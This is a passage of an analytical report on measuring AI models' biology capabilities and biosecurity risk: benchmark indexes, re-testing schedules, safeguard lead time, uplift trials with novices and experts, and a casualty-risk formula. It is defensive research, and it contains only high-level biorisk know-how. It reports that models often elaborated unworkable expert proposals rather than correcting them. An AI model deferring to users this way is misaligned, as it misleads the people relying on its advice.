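An example with invented numbers shows how this links two tests. Suppose both tests have a slope of 0.1, and model A scores 90% on the easy one and 50% on the hard one. Those scores have log-odds of 2.2 and 0. Dividing the difference by the slope puts the hard test 22 index points above the easy one.

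Model B then takes only the hard test and scores 73%, which has log-odds of 1.0. That places B ten index points above A. The formula also predicts that B would score about 96% on the easy test. A gain of 23 percentage points on the hard test therefore represents the same improvement as a gain of six on the easy one.

Nobody knows the slopes or difficulties in advance, so a computer searches for the values that best fit all the benchmark scores at once. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks together. Slopes vary widely. In Epoch AI's example, raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on one benchmark and about 13 on another of equal difficulty. The search produces a range of plausible capabilities for each model, and Epoch AI publishes the average with a 90% interval. It leaves out models with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores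 near 0% or 100% carry little information.

The calculation doesn't use release dates, so any rise in the index over time comes from the scores, not from an assumption that newer models are better.

SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that its index climbs clearly. But some newer models rank below older ones from the same family, because their developers have trained them to refuse more and the index can count refusals as failures. A model's refusal rate can also change after release. SecureBio regularly runs BioTIER, a set of 542 prompts that tests whether models refuse hazardous biology requests and answer harmless ones. In *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered jumped from about 37% to 57% in early November. A change like that could raise an index that penalises refusals.

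An index also hides differences between skills. GPT-6.2 Astra improved on practical virology but declined on molecular biology, and a single number may show no change. A model built for a narrow specialty can score low on Epoch AI's index even if it excels at that specialty. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* argues that a single scale of difficulty can't fit both people and models, because some tests are trivial for people and hard for models. It instead gives each test-taker four abilities. That would suit biology, where skill at planning an experiment and skill at running design software might contribute to quite different threats.

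The index units are also arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 for convenience, and it may revise those anchors. Indexes are useful for seeing whether progress is speeding up, but they are poorly suited to setting thresholds because no value on such a scale corresponds to CB-1 or High.

### What "rapid" is measured against

Scores are most often compared with those of the previous version, but this comparison has become less useful as releases have become more frequent. Between April and November 2026, OpenAI's VCT score rose from 52% to 54%, then 58%, then 61%. No single step was larger than four percentage points, but the total rise of nine points was larger than the gain over the whole preceding year.

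The result also depends on which previous version the tester uses for comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on World-Class Biology, and SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* puts that about nine points above GPT-5.5. But the pre-release GPT-5.5 that SecureBio tested in April scored 53.2%, which would make the gain almost 15 points. A different version or test setup probably explains the difference.

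Measuring gains by calendar time rather than by model release avoids the problem of frequent releases. It also matters more for planning, because engineers need months to build a filter. Calendar-based measurements can still mislead when test conditions change. In cybersecurity, AISI found that allowing models to use more computing power during a test changes both their measured ability and how fast the leading models appear to improve.

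Training compute is the amount of calculation a company uses to build a model. Measuring progress against it shows how much ability improves with each extra unit of compute, which helps a company predict its next model's ability before training ends. People outside the company rarely know how much compute it used.

The most demanding comparison is with a fitted trend. Analysts fit a line to past scores and check whether the new model lies above it. If a three-point gain matches the trend, it is no reason to revise any plan, but a score far above the line suggests that the plan is out of date. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch AI's index, proposes using scores over time to forecast capabilities and detect sudden accelerations.

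Biologists with short records of benchmark scores can draw to some extent on trends in other fields. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (Cai, 2025), a talk on SecureBio's work, reports that trends in biology appear broadly similar to those elsewhere. However, the gap between the cybersecurity and biology tests in 2026 is a reason not to rely too heavily on this similarity.

### Re-testing by compute and by calendar

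Anthropic's testing schedule once explicitly accounted for speed. Its original policy of September 2023, which *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes, required tests for the next level of danger after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", including during training. It also required tests every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools.

Effective compute combines the size of a training run with improvements in method. If a new model performs as well as the old one would have with four times the training compute, its effective compute has risen fourfold, even if the gain came entirely from better algorithms. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) gives this definition and describes how to measure effective compute as an open research question.

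A compute trigger adjusts to the pace of progress. If effective compute grows tenfold in a year, a fourfold rise takes about seven months. If it grows a hundredfold, the same rise takes under four months and the company has to test twice as often. A calendar trigger doesn't adjust, but it has the advantage of catching gains that come after training, when users find better prompts and programmers build better tools around the model. Two weeks of such work by AISI added nearly ten percentage points to one model's score on a set of hacking tasks.

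Anthropic loosened the schedule in October 2024. By Version 2.2, a full assessment was due after a fourfold rise in effective compute, as shown by automated tests in risky subjects, or after six months of accumulated improvements to existing models. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing unless the officer in charge of the policy ordered it. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objected that the company had promised only to check "routinely" whether an assessment was due, and that a firm six-month limit would have been better. The objection is fair, because a trigger offers no protection if the company can decide when to check it.

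Version 2.2 also asked testers for an informal forecast of how much scores would rise before the next round. If a model was just below a threshold, the company could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold step until stronger safeguards were ready. The policy thus directly took the speed of improvement into account without changing the threshold.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, in force from February 2026, reorganised the policy around Risk Reports. According to *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*, these describe the models' capabilities, the possible threats and the protections against them, and Anthropic publishes one every three to six months. The July revision, Version 3.4, has the same structure. Outsiders know roughly when to expect each report, but a company can release several models in that time, as OpenAI did in 2026, so periodic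 reports can't replace tests before each release.

### Lead time

Speed matters because safeguards take time to build. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 60 on some test, and the safeguards need five months of work. These numbers are invented. If scores rise two points a month, they will rise ten points while the work goes on, so it must start when the best model scores 50. If scores rise four points a month, it must start at 40. In general,

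starting score = danger line − (monthly rise × months of work)

The danger line is 60 in both cases. Faster progress moves only the point at which the company has to begin preparing.

Infrequent testing lowers the starting score further. A company that tests every three months may not learn that it has passed the starting score until three months later, so it should allow eight months instead of five. It would have to start at a score of 44 if scores rise two points a month, or 28 if they rise four.

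A company that hasn't prepared safeguards in advance can hold a finished model back until they are ready, which would protect the public from the released product. But waiting puts the company at a disadvantage when competitors are releasing models every few weeks, and it will have to decide when the pressure to release is greatest. Thieves could also steal the model while it waits for release. Version 2.2 allowed for stopgaps, such as blocking answers in one subject or passing those questions to a weaker model. These are quick to install, but they also shut out legitimate biologists.

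Preparing too early is a smaller mistake than preparing too late. If progress slows, the company will have spent engineers' time on filters it doesn't yet need, but it can leave them switched off. A rising trend can therefore justify building safeguards even when the evidence is too weak to justify imposing them on users.

Governments also need lead time. SecureBio cites the public release of Anthropic's Claude Fable in 2026, when officials feared that users could get around the model's safeguards against hacking. The Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals, and the company withdrew the model worldwide. The department later lifted its restrictions. SecureBio fears a similarly rushed response over biology, where the danger is harder to measure, and wants independent testing and rules for user access in place beforehand.

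AISI calls the time between defenders learning of a capability and malicious users being able to exploit it an "adaptation buffer". Safeguards can provide this time, but open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of their protections, limit how long it lasts. In July 2026, AISI found that the best open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. If biology is similar, even perfect safeguards on the leading models would delay misuse by only about half a year, and society would have to use that time to strengthen its other defences.

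### When trends bend or jump

The lead-time calculation assumes a steady rate, but cybersecurity provides good evidence against relying on one. AISI measures the length of hacking task, in human working time, that a model can complete reliably. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). At the faster rate, a company that had allowed 16 months for two doublings would have had little more than nine. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded even the faster trend, and AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a new trend.

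Biology-related scores can jump too. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's VCT score rose by about four points, while its score on MedChemBench, the company's drug-chemistry test, rose by 25. A forecast based on the VCT's pace would have badly underestimated the rise on MedChemBench. In the invented example, a 25-point jump would take a model from 45, safely below the point where work has to start, to 70, well past the danger line, with no version in between that could have served as a warning.

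A company can allow for this by leaving a margin. If it thinks the next version could gain as much as 12 points, the safeguards must be ready when the current model scores 48. If scores rise two points a month and the safeguards take five months to prepare, work has to begin at 38. A larger margin soon puts the starting point below the scores that current models already have. Under the formula, work then has to begin immediately, however fast scores are rising.

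Jumps are therefore a reason to prepare early rather than wait for a forecast. They also make it more important to test each model before release, since that is the only check that doesn't depend on a forecast. The harder problem in biology is that nobody knows which score marks the danger threshold. SecureBio expects danger to increase along a spectrum, depending on how much a model helps people with each stage of the work.

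## What trials with people show about rising scores

Uplift trials usually compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet. In the trials so far, models helped novices a great deal with written questions but only slightly, if at all, with work in a real laboratory.

In 2024, researchers at RAND found that people planning a biological attack on paper did not do significantly better with a language model than with the internet alone. OpenAI's trial of GPT-4, published the same year, involved 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. The gains were less than one point on a ten-point scale, small enough to be due to chance.

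### The Active Site laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a working laboratory. The researchers ran the trial between June and August 2025 for Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, which advised on the design but had no authority over it.

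The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' practical experience with the main techniques. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual filters for dangerous requests. The models included o3, which had scored twice the expert baseline on the VCT. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to a group, then up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks.

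The five tasks used harmless material and together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and they had to choose materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced each one.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production. Four people with access to models did so, compared with five who had only the internet. The P value in the table is the chance of a result at least this favourable to the models if access to them made no difference.

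| Task | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) | 0.33 |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) | 0.06 |
| DNA assembly | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) | 0.75 |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) | 0.19 |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) | 0.29 |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | 0.76 |

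None of the differences reaches the usual standard of a P value below 0.05, though cell culture comes closest. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, 80% of those with models succeeded at cell culture, compared with 63% of those without, and this difference does meet the standard (P = 0.025). But this is one of several secondary comparisons, and Hong and colleagues did not adjust for their number, so the result is suggestive at most. People with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average.

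The main result is weak evidence because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but only about 6% of participants succeeded. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. Hong and colleagues calculated that such a trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if models had doubled the odds of finishing, and a 73% chance if models had tripled them.

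Hong and colleagues also fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks at once. It assumes that the effects of AI help on different tasks are related, so each task provides some information about the others, and it allows for some participants being more skilled. It estimates that access to AI models multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% chance of containing the true value if the assumptions hold, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that AI models help at all is 85.5%. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after the trial, when they knew that completion rates were low, so it carries less weight than the planned comparison. It is still the best single estimate of how much mid-2025 AI models help with laboratory work. The improvement is probably modest, possibly zero, and very unlikely to be threefold.

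Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps. The model group had a higher completion rate on all of them except the last step of DNA assembly. This also suggests that models helped people start the tasks and get further in them, which might lead to more completed tasks in a longer trial.

### Bad advice and inexperienced hands

Models that outscore virologists did little to help novices, perhaps because the novices lacked the manual skill to carry out good advice, or because the advice was bad.

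Some of the evidence fits the first explanation. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, probably because a video can show a technique that text can only describe. People who used the models more did no better at cell culture. But Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, also blames the models' advice. He said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

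Rodriguez, Mak and Admans tried to separate the two in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND. They read the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. The DNA assembly task began with choosing materials, which participants could do entirely at a computer, so a good model should have been able to help. Hong and colleagues had recorded 56 people in the model group as choosing correctly. Only 12 of them completed the task, which made it look as if nearly four in five had failed at the practical work.

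However, many of the 56 had requested wrong materials along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. According to the notebooks, only 29 people made a final attempt that could have worked. The success rate at the bench was therefore 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56).

As a rough calculation, suppose all 60 people in the model group who requested materials had received correct advice, and 41% of them had then succeeded. About 25 of the 77 people in the group, or 32%, would have completed the task, compared with 18% of the internet-only group. The ratio of success rates would have risen from 0.85 to about 1.75. This estimate is optimistic, because the people who chose correctly were probably also more careful at the bench. But it suggests that better advice from the model could have changed the result for this task without any improvement in participants' lab skills.

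Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. The older models also handled badly written prompts much worse. Benchmarks don't reveal this weakness because experts write the questions and include the details that matter, which a novice may not be able to identify.

The trial also gives some reason to doubt that inexperience is a strong barrier. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. Hong and colleagues had expected beginners to find cell culture hard, because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet 55% of the internet-only group managed it. Natural ability mattered about as much as the models did. Scoring one standard deviation higher on a reasoning test multiplied a participant's odds of success at cell culture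 by 1.9, and being in the model group multiplied them by about 1.8.

Five people also completed the core tasks without AI help. Low uplift therefore means only that models added little to what some novices could already do when someone else supplied the laboratory, not that the risk is low.

### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) reported a very different result the same month in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology tasks done entirely at a computer. Ten participants without a scientific background, whose degrees were in subjects such as film and English, took the written tests, alternating between working with models and working with only the internet. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program in Python, did the longer design and coding tasks, each under only one of the two conditions.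 The longest task allowed 13 hours. The models were of the same generation as Active Site's and included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

On the VCT, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without. The expert baseline in this study was 22.2%, so people with no training in biology outscored virologists when using models. On the HPCT, SecureBio's test of practical work with human pathogens, novices scored 41.3% with models and 10.4% without, while experts scored 31.0%. Experts outscored novices with models on standard molecular biology, 32.5% to 25.3%.

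Zhang and colleagues report that, overall, novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or about 3.4 times.

Models did not help on every task. On a long virology design task, participants with models scored 53% and those without scored 58%, a difference that chance could explain. Zhang and colleagues had given both groups the key scientific paper, so there was less for the models to find. On one of the three ABC-Bench tasks, neither group scored any points.

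The size of the gain is uncertain. The same ten people gave all the written answers, so the result depends heavily on how they used the models. They knew when they had a model, which may have affected how hard they tried. A few also found questions from two of the public benchmarks online. These problems are unlikely to explain a fivefold difference on the VCT, whose questions were harder to find.

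Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with models had little difficulty with the models' safeguards. The figure is the share whose notes gave no sign of difficulty, which is weaker evidence than the claim suggests, and it concerns the safeguards of 2025.

The novices scored 28%, worse than the models they were using. o3 alone had scored 43.8% on the full VCT, though the comparison is inexact because participants answered only a sample of the questions and chose among several models. It is still fairer than the comparison in Hindustan Times, which sets the novices' score beside 55% to 61% for the latest models working alone. Much of that gap arises because those models are newer than the ones the novices had. Most participants tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing different models' answers. Those who deferred more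 to the models tended to score higher, and a beginner who overrules a model on a virology question will usually make the answer worse.

The novices' VCT results give a rough idea of how much a rise in a model's score might raise its users' scores. With models, the novices gained about 23 points. If they had copied o3's answers, they would have gained about 39, so they captured a little under 60% of the available improvement. If novices captured the same share from a model that scores 61%, they would score about 38%, so a 17-point gain for the model would become a gain of about ten points for the person. This is only an illustration, because the share could easily change as people get used to relying on models, and it applies only to answering questions.

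### How both results can be true

The two trials used similar models but found very different amounts of uplift, and chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Active Site's credible interval for a typical laboratory task has an upper bound of 2.62, well below the roughly 3.4-fold improvement in accuracy that the other trial found on computer-based tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two, suggests that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work.

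The most obvious reason is that a written task ends with the answer, while in a laboratory the person still has to carry it out, notice when something has gone wrong and describe the problem well enough to get useful help. A VCT question already includes a specialist's description of the problem, often with the right image attached. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the people with access to models never uploaded an image.

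Completing a long procedure also requires success at every stage, so a model that improves one step will add little to the number of people who finish if most of them fail at another. Active Site's participants did better at cell culture when they used models, but most of them still failed at DNA assembly, so the gain barely increased the number who finished.

Part of the difference comes from how well people did without a model. Novices with only the internet scored 5% on the VCT, which left room for a twentyfold improvement. In cell culture, 55% of the internet-only group succeeded, so even a perfect assistant could not have multiplied the success rate by more than about 1.8. Comparing multiples from different trials is misleading unless the groups without models performed similarly.

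Dividing the work into digital and physical parts is still too simple. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the laboratory failures began with a choice made at a computer, where models should have been strongest. Models of the same generation could raise scores on one set of digital tasks and give bad advice on another. A high benchmark score is good evidence that people will get better answers to similar questions, but much weaker evidence about tasks unlike any question on the benchmark.

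### Anthropic's trials of written plans

Anthropic has run uplift trials on several of its own models. Participants write plans or protocols and graders score them, but nobody carries them out. These trials therefore test something harder than answering a benchmark question but easier than laboratory work.

| Model | Participants | Written task | Score with the model, compared with internet only |
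|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Novices, in groups of 8 to 10 | Acquiring a biological weapon | 63% against 25%, or 2.5 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Biologists at doctoral level | Reconstructing a virus | 1.97 times |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 33 biologists at doctoral level | Complex biological protocols | 64% against 37%, or 1.7 times |

The fall in the multiples from one row to the next doesn't mean the models became less helpful, because the first trial involved novices and the later ones involved specialists, whose unaided scores are higher. A group that starts at 25% can improve at most fourfold, while one that starts at 37% can improve at most 2.7 times. The scores themselves are more informative, and specialists using Mythos Preview gained a substantial 27 points.

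Users of Opus 4.6 did worse than users of Opus 4.5, but with groups this small, a slightly better model could easily produce a slightly worse result. If individual scores typically vary by 25 points, an assumed figure, the difference between two groups of ten has a standard error of about 11 points. Trials of this size can detect a large effect, such as the one for Opus 4, but they are too small to rank successive versions.

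The plans were better, but according to Hindustan Times, every protocol that specialists wrote with Anthropic's models still contained critical errors that would have made it fail in a real experiment. When an expert proposed something unworkable, the model often elaborated on it instead of suggesting an alternative. One evaluator noted that Mythos recommended steps that would have guaranteed failure.

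For its strongest models, Anthropic also runs an exercise with teams of experts. It tested Mythos 5.2 on two scenarios, one involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one involving rare-earth metals, with 16 participants in each and a limit of 16 hours. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of the 16 in the other said they could not have finished in time without Mythos 5.2.

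On this evidence, the model can cut about three weeks of work to two days. But no report from any model has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found the model very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging whether an idea was new or which technical details mattered. The time savings and the low feasibility scores are compatible, because a team can produce a plan much faster and the plan can still be impractical.

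The estimate of 15 days also deserves less confidence than a trial result would, because graders judged how long the work would have taken and nobody timed a team doing the same work unaided. The feasibility scores are judgements too, but they are more directly relevant to whether a model has crossed CB-2, which concerns what a team could develop and use.

### Trials since mid-2026

No public laboratory trial appears to have tested 2026 models with novices. Active Site planned to publish a follow-up before the end of the year, and Torres said newer models seemed less likely to invent plausible but wrong genetic sequences. That would reduce one cause of failure in the first trial, but only the follow-up can show how many more people succeed as a result.

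The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), from the American AI company Reflection, describes a trial in which novices wrote plans for reconstructing a virus. They had help from either Reflection's model, Beam, or Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Graders checked the plans for 14 elements that a workable plan would need. Fewer of the plans written with Beam scored above zero, and the best of them scored lower than the best written with Kimi K3. The trial was too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

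The choice of comparison matters more than the size here. Reflection wanted to know whether releasing Beam would add to the risk from models that people already had, and the result is weak evidence that it would not. But comparing two models cannot show how much either helps beyond the internet, since both could provide considerable uplift and still score about the same. Reflection's laboratory trials for more capable models are at an early stage.

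### What these designs can miss

Trial results tend to be out of date by the time they are published. A team of four spent more than a year setting up Active Site's trial, according to METR (2026), an AI evaluation group whose researcher Luca Righetti helped run the trial. The results came out six months after the last session, and by then companies had released several stronger models. A finding of little uplift in mid-2025 therefore can't establish that a model released now is below a threshold.

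The trials probably understate what people could achieve because they limited participants' time. Active Site's participants had at most 156 hours in the laboratory and could not study the tasks at home, whereas someone determined to cause harm could spend a year on them. More time would also help people without models, so it would be more certain to raise the number who succeed than to raise the uplift.

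Motivation has a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues paid their written-test participants by the hour, with no reward for correct answers. Active Site paid a bonus for completing the protocol, but its students had little other reason to persist after weeks of failed attempts. A strongly motivated person might check advice more carefully and learn to write better prompts.

Active Site provided a fully equipped laboratory with the right materials in stock, and it set the tasks separately, so nobody had to combine them into one project. Success rates would be lower outside these conditions, with or without a model. The effect on uplift is harder to predict, because a model might help people obtain equipment and organise a project, which the trial didn't test.

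The choice of participants matters for the thresholds. Only about one in seven of Active Site's participants had at least a bachelor's degree in any subject, so most had less training than the science graduates Anthropic gives as an example in CB-1. Someone with more training would ask better questions and catch more of a model's mistakes. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-term Resilience, a British think tank, told Hindustan Times that people with advanced biology degrees might have a better chance of uplift. Public laboratory trials have concentrated on novices, and the evidence on specialists comes from written plans.

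Finally, the trials use harmless substitutes. Published experiments have not shown whether models can help anyone make a real pathogen, or produce one on the scale a weapon would require. Making the components of a biological weapon to test this would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention, so anyone estimating the risk of an attack has to extrapolate from the substitutes.

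## Estimating how much a score gain adds to the risk of an attack

A benchmark score or a trial result describes help with part of the work. To estimate harm from it, an analyst also has to judge how many people would attempt an attack, how likely they are to get through everything else, and how much damage a success would do. Anterola and colleagues combine these in one formula:

risk = *N* × *P* × *H*

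*N* is the number of attempts a year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *H* is the expected number of casualties from a successful attempt. A model's contribution is the risk with the model minus the risk without it, summed over all kinds of attack.

An attempt succeeds only if the attacker gets through a series of stages, from planning to use, so *P* is a product:

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ

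Each *p* is the chance of completing a stage for someone who has already completed the earlier ones. Using the whole group's success rate for each stage instead can greatly underestimate the chance of completing them all. In the internet-only group of Active Site's laboratory trial, 55%, 18% and 12% of people succeeded at the three core tasks. Multiplying those rates gives 1.2%, but more than five times as many people (6.6%) completed all three, because people who were good at one task tended to be good at the others.

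### A worked example

Suppose an attack has three stages. The first is informational, meaning it requires only reading and planning, and the other two depend on hands-on work and materials. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Situation | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.0015 |
| A model helps with stage 1 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.0045 |
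| A better model adds ten points at stage 1 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.0050 |
| A better model adds ten points at stage 2 instead | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.0135 |

The first model triples the chance of success. Its successor can raise that chance by at most ten percentage points, or 11%, at the same stage, because a probability cannot exceed 1. The same ten-point increase at stage 2 would triple the chance of success again.

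Raising a stage's probability from *p* to *p*′ multiplies the whole product by *p*′/*p*, so no stage can multiply it by more than 1/*p*. With the starting values, the limit is 3.3 for stage 1, 20 for stage 2 and 10 for stage 3. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which sets out the method that Anterola and colleagues apply, concludes that there is little value in asking experts how much a model raises a probability that was already very high before language models.

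Scores can keep rising while risk barely changes if the benchmark measures a stage of an attack at which people using a model already nearly always succeed. Anterola and colleagues think this has happened at the earliest stage, where models have saturated OpenAI's written questions about biological threats.

Gains at an early stage can add to the risk even when a later stage remains difficult. Here the probability that an attempt succeeds has tripled to 0.0045, although stages 2 and 3 are as hard as before. With two attempts a year and 100,000 casualties per success, expected casualties rise from 300 a year to 900. Anterola and colleagues suggest that such gains may not meaningfully affect the real risk, which is reasonable in absolute terms, since 0.0045 is still a small probability. Further gains at stage 1 are unimportant because there is so little room left for improvement there.

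The calculation also has to be done separately for different attackers, because one benchmark score can't represent all of them. An expert team might start at 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, which gives 0.081. A model that perfects stage 1 improves the team's chance of success by only 11%, but this adds 0.009, which is twice the novice's entire chance of success with the first model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* similarly suggests that states and other groups with large resources may gain less in relative terms, but that a small improvement can matter more in their hands. The review also distinguishes between lone actors, who are still constrained by practical work; organised groups, which can pool skills; and insiders, who may already have the access that safeguards exist to control.

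### More than one way through a stage

Some stages offer several routes, and the attacker needs only one to work. If the routes succeed or fail independently, the chance of getting through the stage is

*p* = 1 − (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂)(1 − *r*₃)…

where each *r* is the chance that one route works. Suppose stage 2 in the example has three routes, each with a 5% chance. The stage's probability is then 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, and the attack's chance of success without a model is 0.0043 instead of 0.0015. An analyst who considered only one route would have thought the bottleneck almost three times as strong as it was.

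A model could also help by opening a new route. If the original route has a 5% chance of success, adding one with a 20% chance raises the chance of passing the stage to 24%, even if the original route gets no easier.

Anterola and colleagues treat two of their six stages this way, and conclude that a bottleneck at either stage offers less protection than a simple product suggests. They concede that experts disagree about the number of usable alternatives. The formula exaggerates the effect if the routes fail for the same reason. Three routes give a person little more chance than one if all three require a skill that the person lacks.

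### The dispute over practical barriers

How much a rise in scores adds to risk depends on which stages of an attack stop would-be attackers. Sceptics argue that attackers need hands-on skill, materials and infrastructure, which a model can't supply by answering questions. Ho and Berg quote one sceptic, Norwood, who accepts that AI could help with design but argues that any design needs repeated real-world testing. Norwood calls the move to the physical world "a significant pinch point."

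The best experimental evidence for this view is Active Site's trial, in which models did not increase the number of novices who finished the core tasks, even in a stocked laboratory. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (War on the Rocks, October 2026) says that AI tools already beat experts at some design tasks, but that they will not enable anyone to manufacture a virus without access to vital parts of the biology supply chain. The article describes a biotechnology company that used AI to redesign a harmless virus for delivering gene therapy. The work took months, and the most expensive steps were probably manufacturing and animal testing, which would have been necessary even with a better chatbot.

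A 1995 attack also offers some support. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made a chemical weapon and killed 14 people with it on the Tokyo subway. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (February 2026) recounts that the cult had planned a much more effective release, which could have killed hundreds, but failed to work out how to carry it out. In the same article, Jasper Götting of SecureBio says that researchers understand this operational side less well than the laboratory side. That leaves doubt in both directions, since models have also become useful for planning and logistics.

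The opposing argument is that these barriers are lower than they look and are getting lower. Jia and colleagues object to calling everything from pipetting to expert judgement "tacit knowledge", as if it were one barrier. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without it, and can learn to run a whole protocol in weeks to months, but that learning to diagnose a failure nobody has documented takes years. They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, so basic laboratory competence is common.

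Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, though not to the simplest forms of misuse. If they are right about manual skill, the remaining barrier is mostly troubleshooting, which is close to what the VCT measures. A higher VCT score would then matter more than the sceptics believe, provided the model's advice also holds up when a beginner asks the question, which it often failed to do in Active Site's trial.

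The argument that materials and equipment are the true bottleneck is also old. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced that test, gave three replies. First, automation, outsourcing and community laboratories may weaken the bottleneck over time. Second, some kinds of knowledge help people get past it. Third, knowledge of more dangerous threats raises the expected harm of a success (*H* in the formula) even if successes remain just as rare (the same *P*).

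There is now more evidence for the first reply. Anterola and colleagues and the biosecurity review describe several systems that move AI from giving advice towards doing the work:

- CRISPR-GPT plans gene-editing experiments, and junior researchers have used it to complete some successfully.
- The Virtual Lab combined AI agents with protein-design software to produce 92 small antibodies against the virus that causes COVID-19, which researchers then tested in a laboratory.
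- BioMARS uses AI agents and a two-armed robot to grow cells, with results comparable to manual work.
- LabOS connects agents to smart glasses and robots that assist people during experiments.

AI models have written complete genomes for bacteriophages, and 16 of these genomes worked when researchers built them. But the review found no published study in which researchers confirmed that a new human pathogen designed by AI worked.

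Trained scientists with good equipment did almost all of this work. It is strong evidence that AI can take over individual steps, but much weaker evidence that an outsider could use the same systems to complete the whole chain. A robot can replace skilled hands only for someone who has access to it. The practical barriers were therefore probably still the main protection against a lone novice at the time of the 2025 trial. They were always weaker against a team with a laboratory and some training, and automation will probably weaken them against such teams first.

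Anterola and colleagues reach a similar view. They describe the practical barriers as still limiting attackers but weakening, so the barriers can be relied on only for a limited time and have to be checked repeatedly. In their formula, a sustained rise in the chance of completing the practical stages would be a much more serious warning than another rise in written test scores.

### How many people would try

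Most of the dispute concerns *P*, but a model could also raise *N*. AI Frontiers based its claim that public models increase biological risk by orders of magnitude mainly on a rise in *N*. It argued that risk had been low because only a few hundred people from the top virology programmes had the skills to start a pandemic, and none of them had wanted to. It said language models could give those skills to hundreds of millions of people, some of whom might want to start one.

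Ability has not been a good predictor of attacks so far. The United States produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, according to Transformer, but the country's deadliest biological attack of modern times is still the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. This shows that the desire to carry out such an attack is very rare among trained biologists. It is weaker evidence about the wider public, because years of training may put off or filter out the people most likely to misuse what they learn, and people can use a chatbot without that training.

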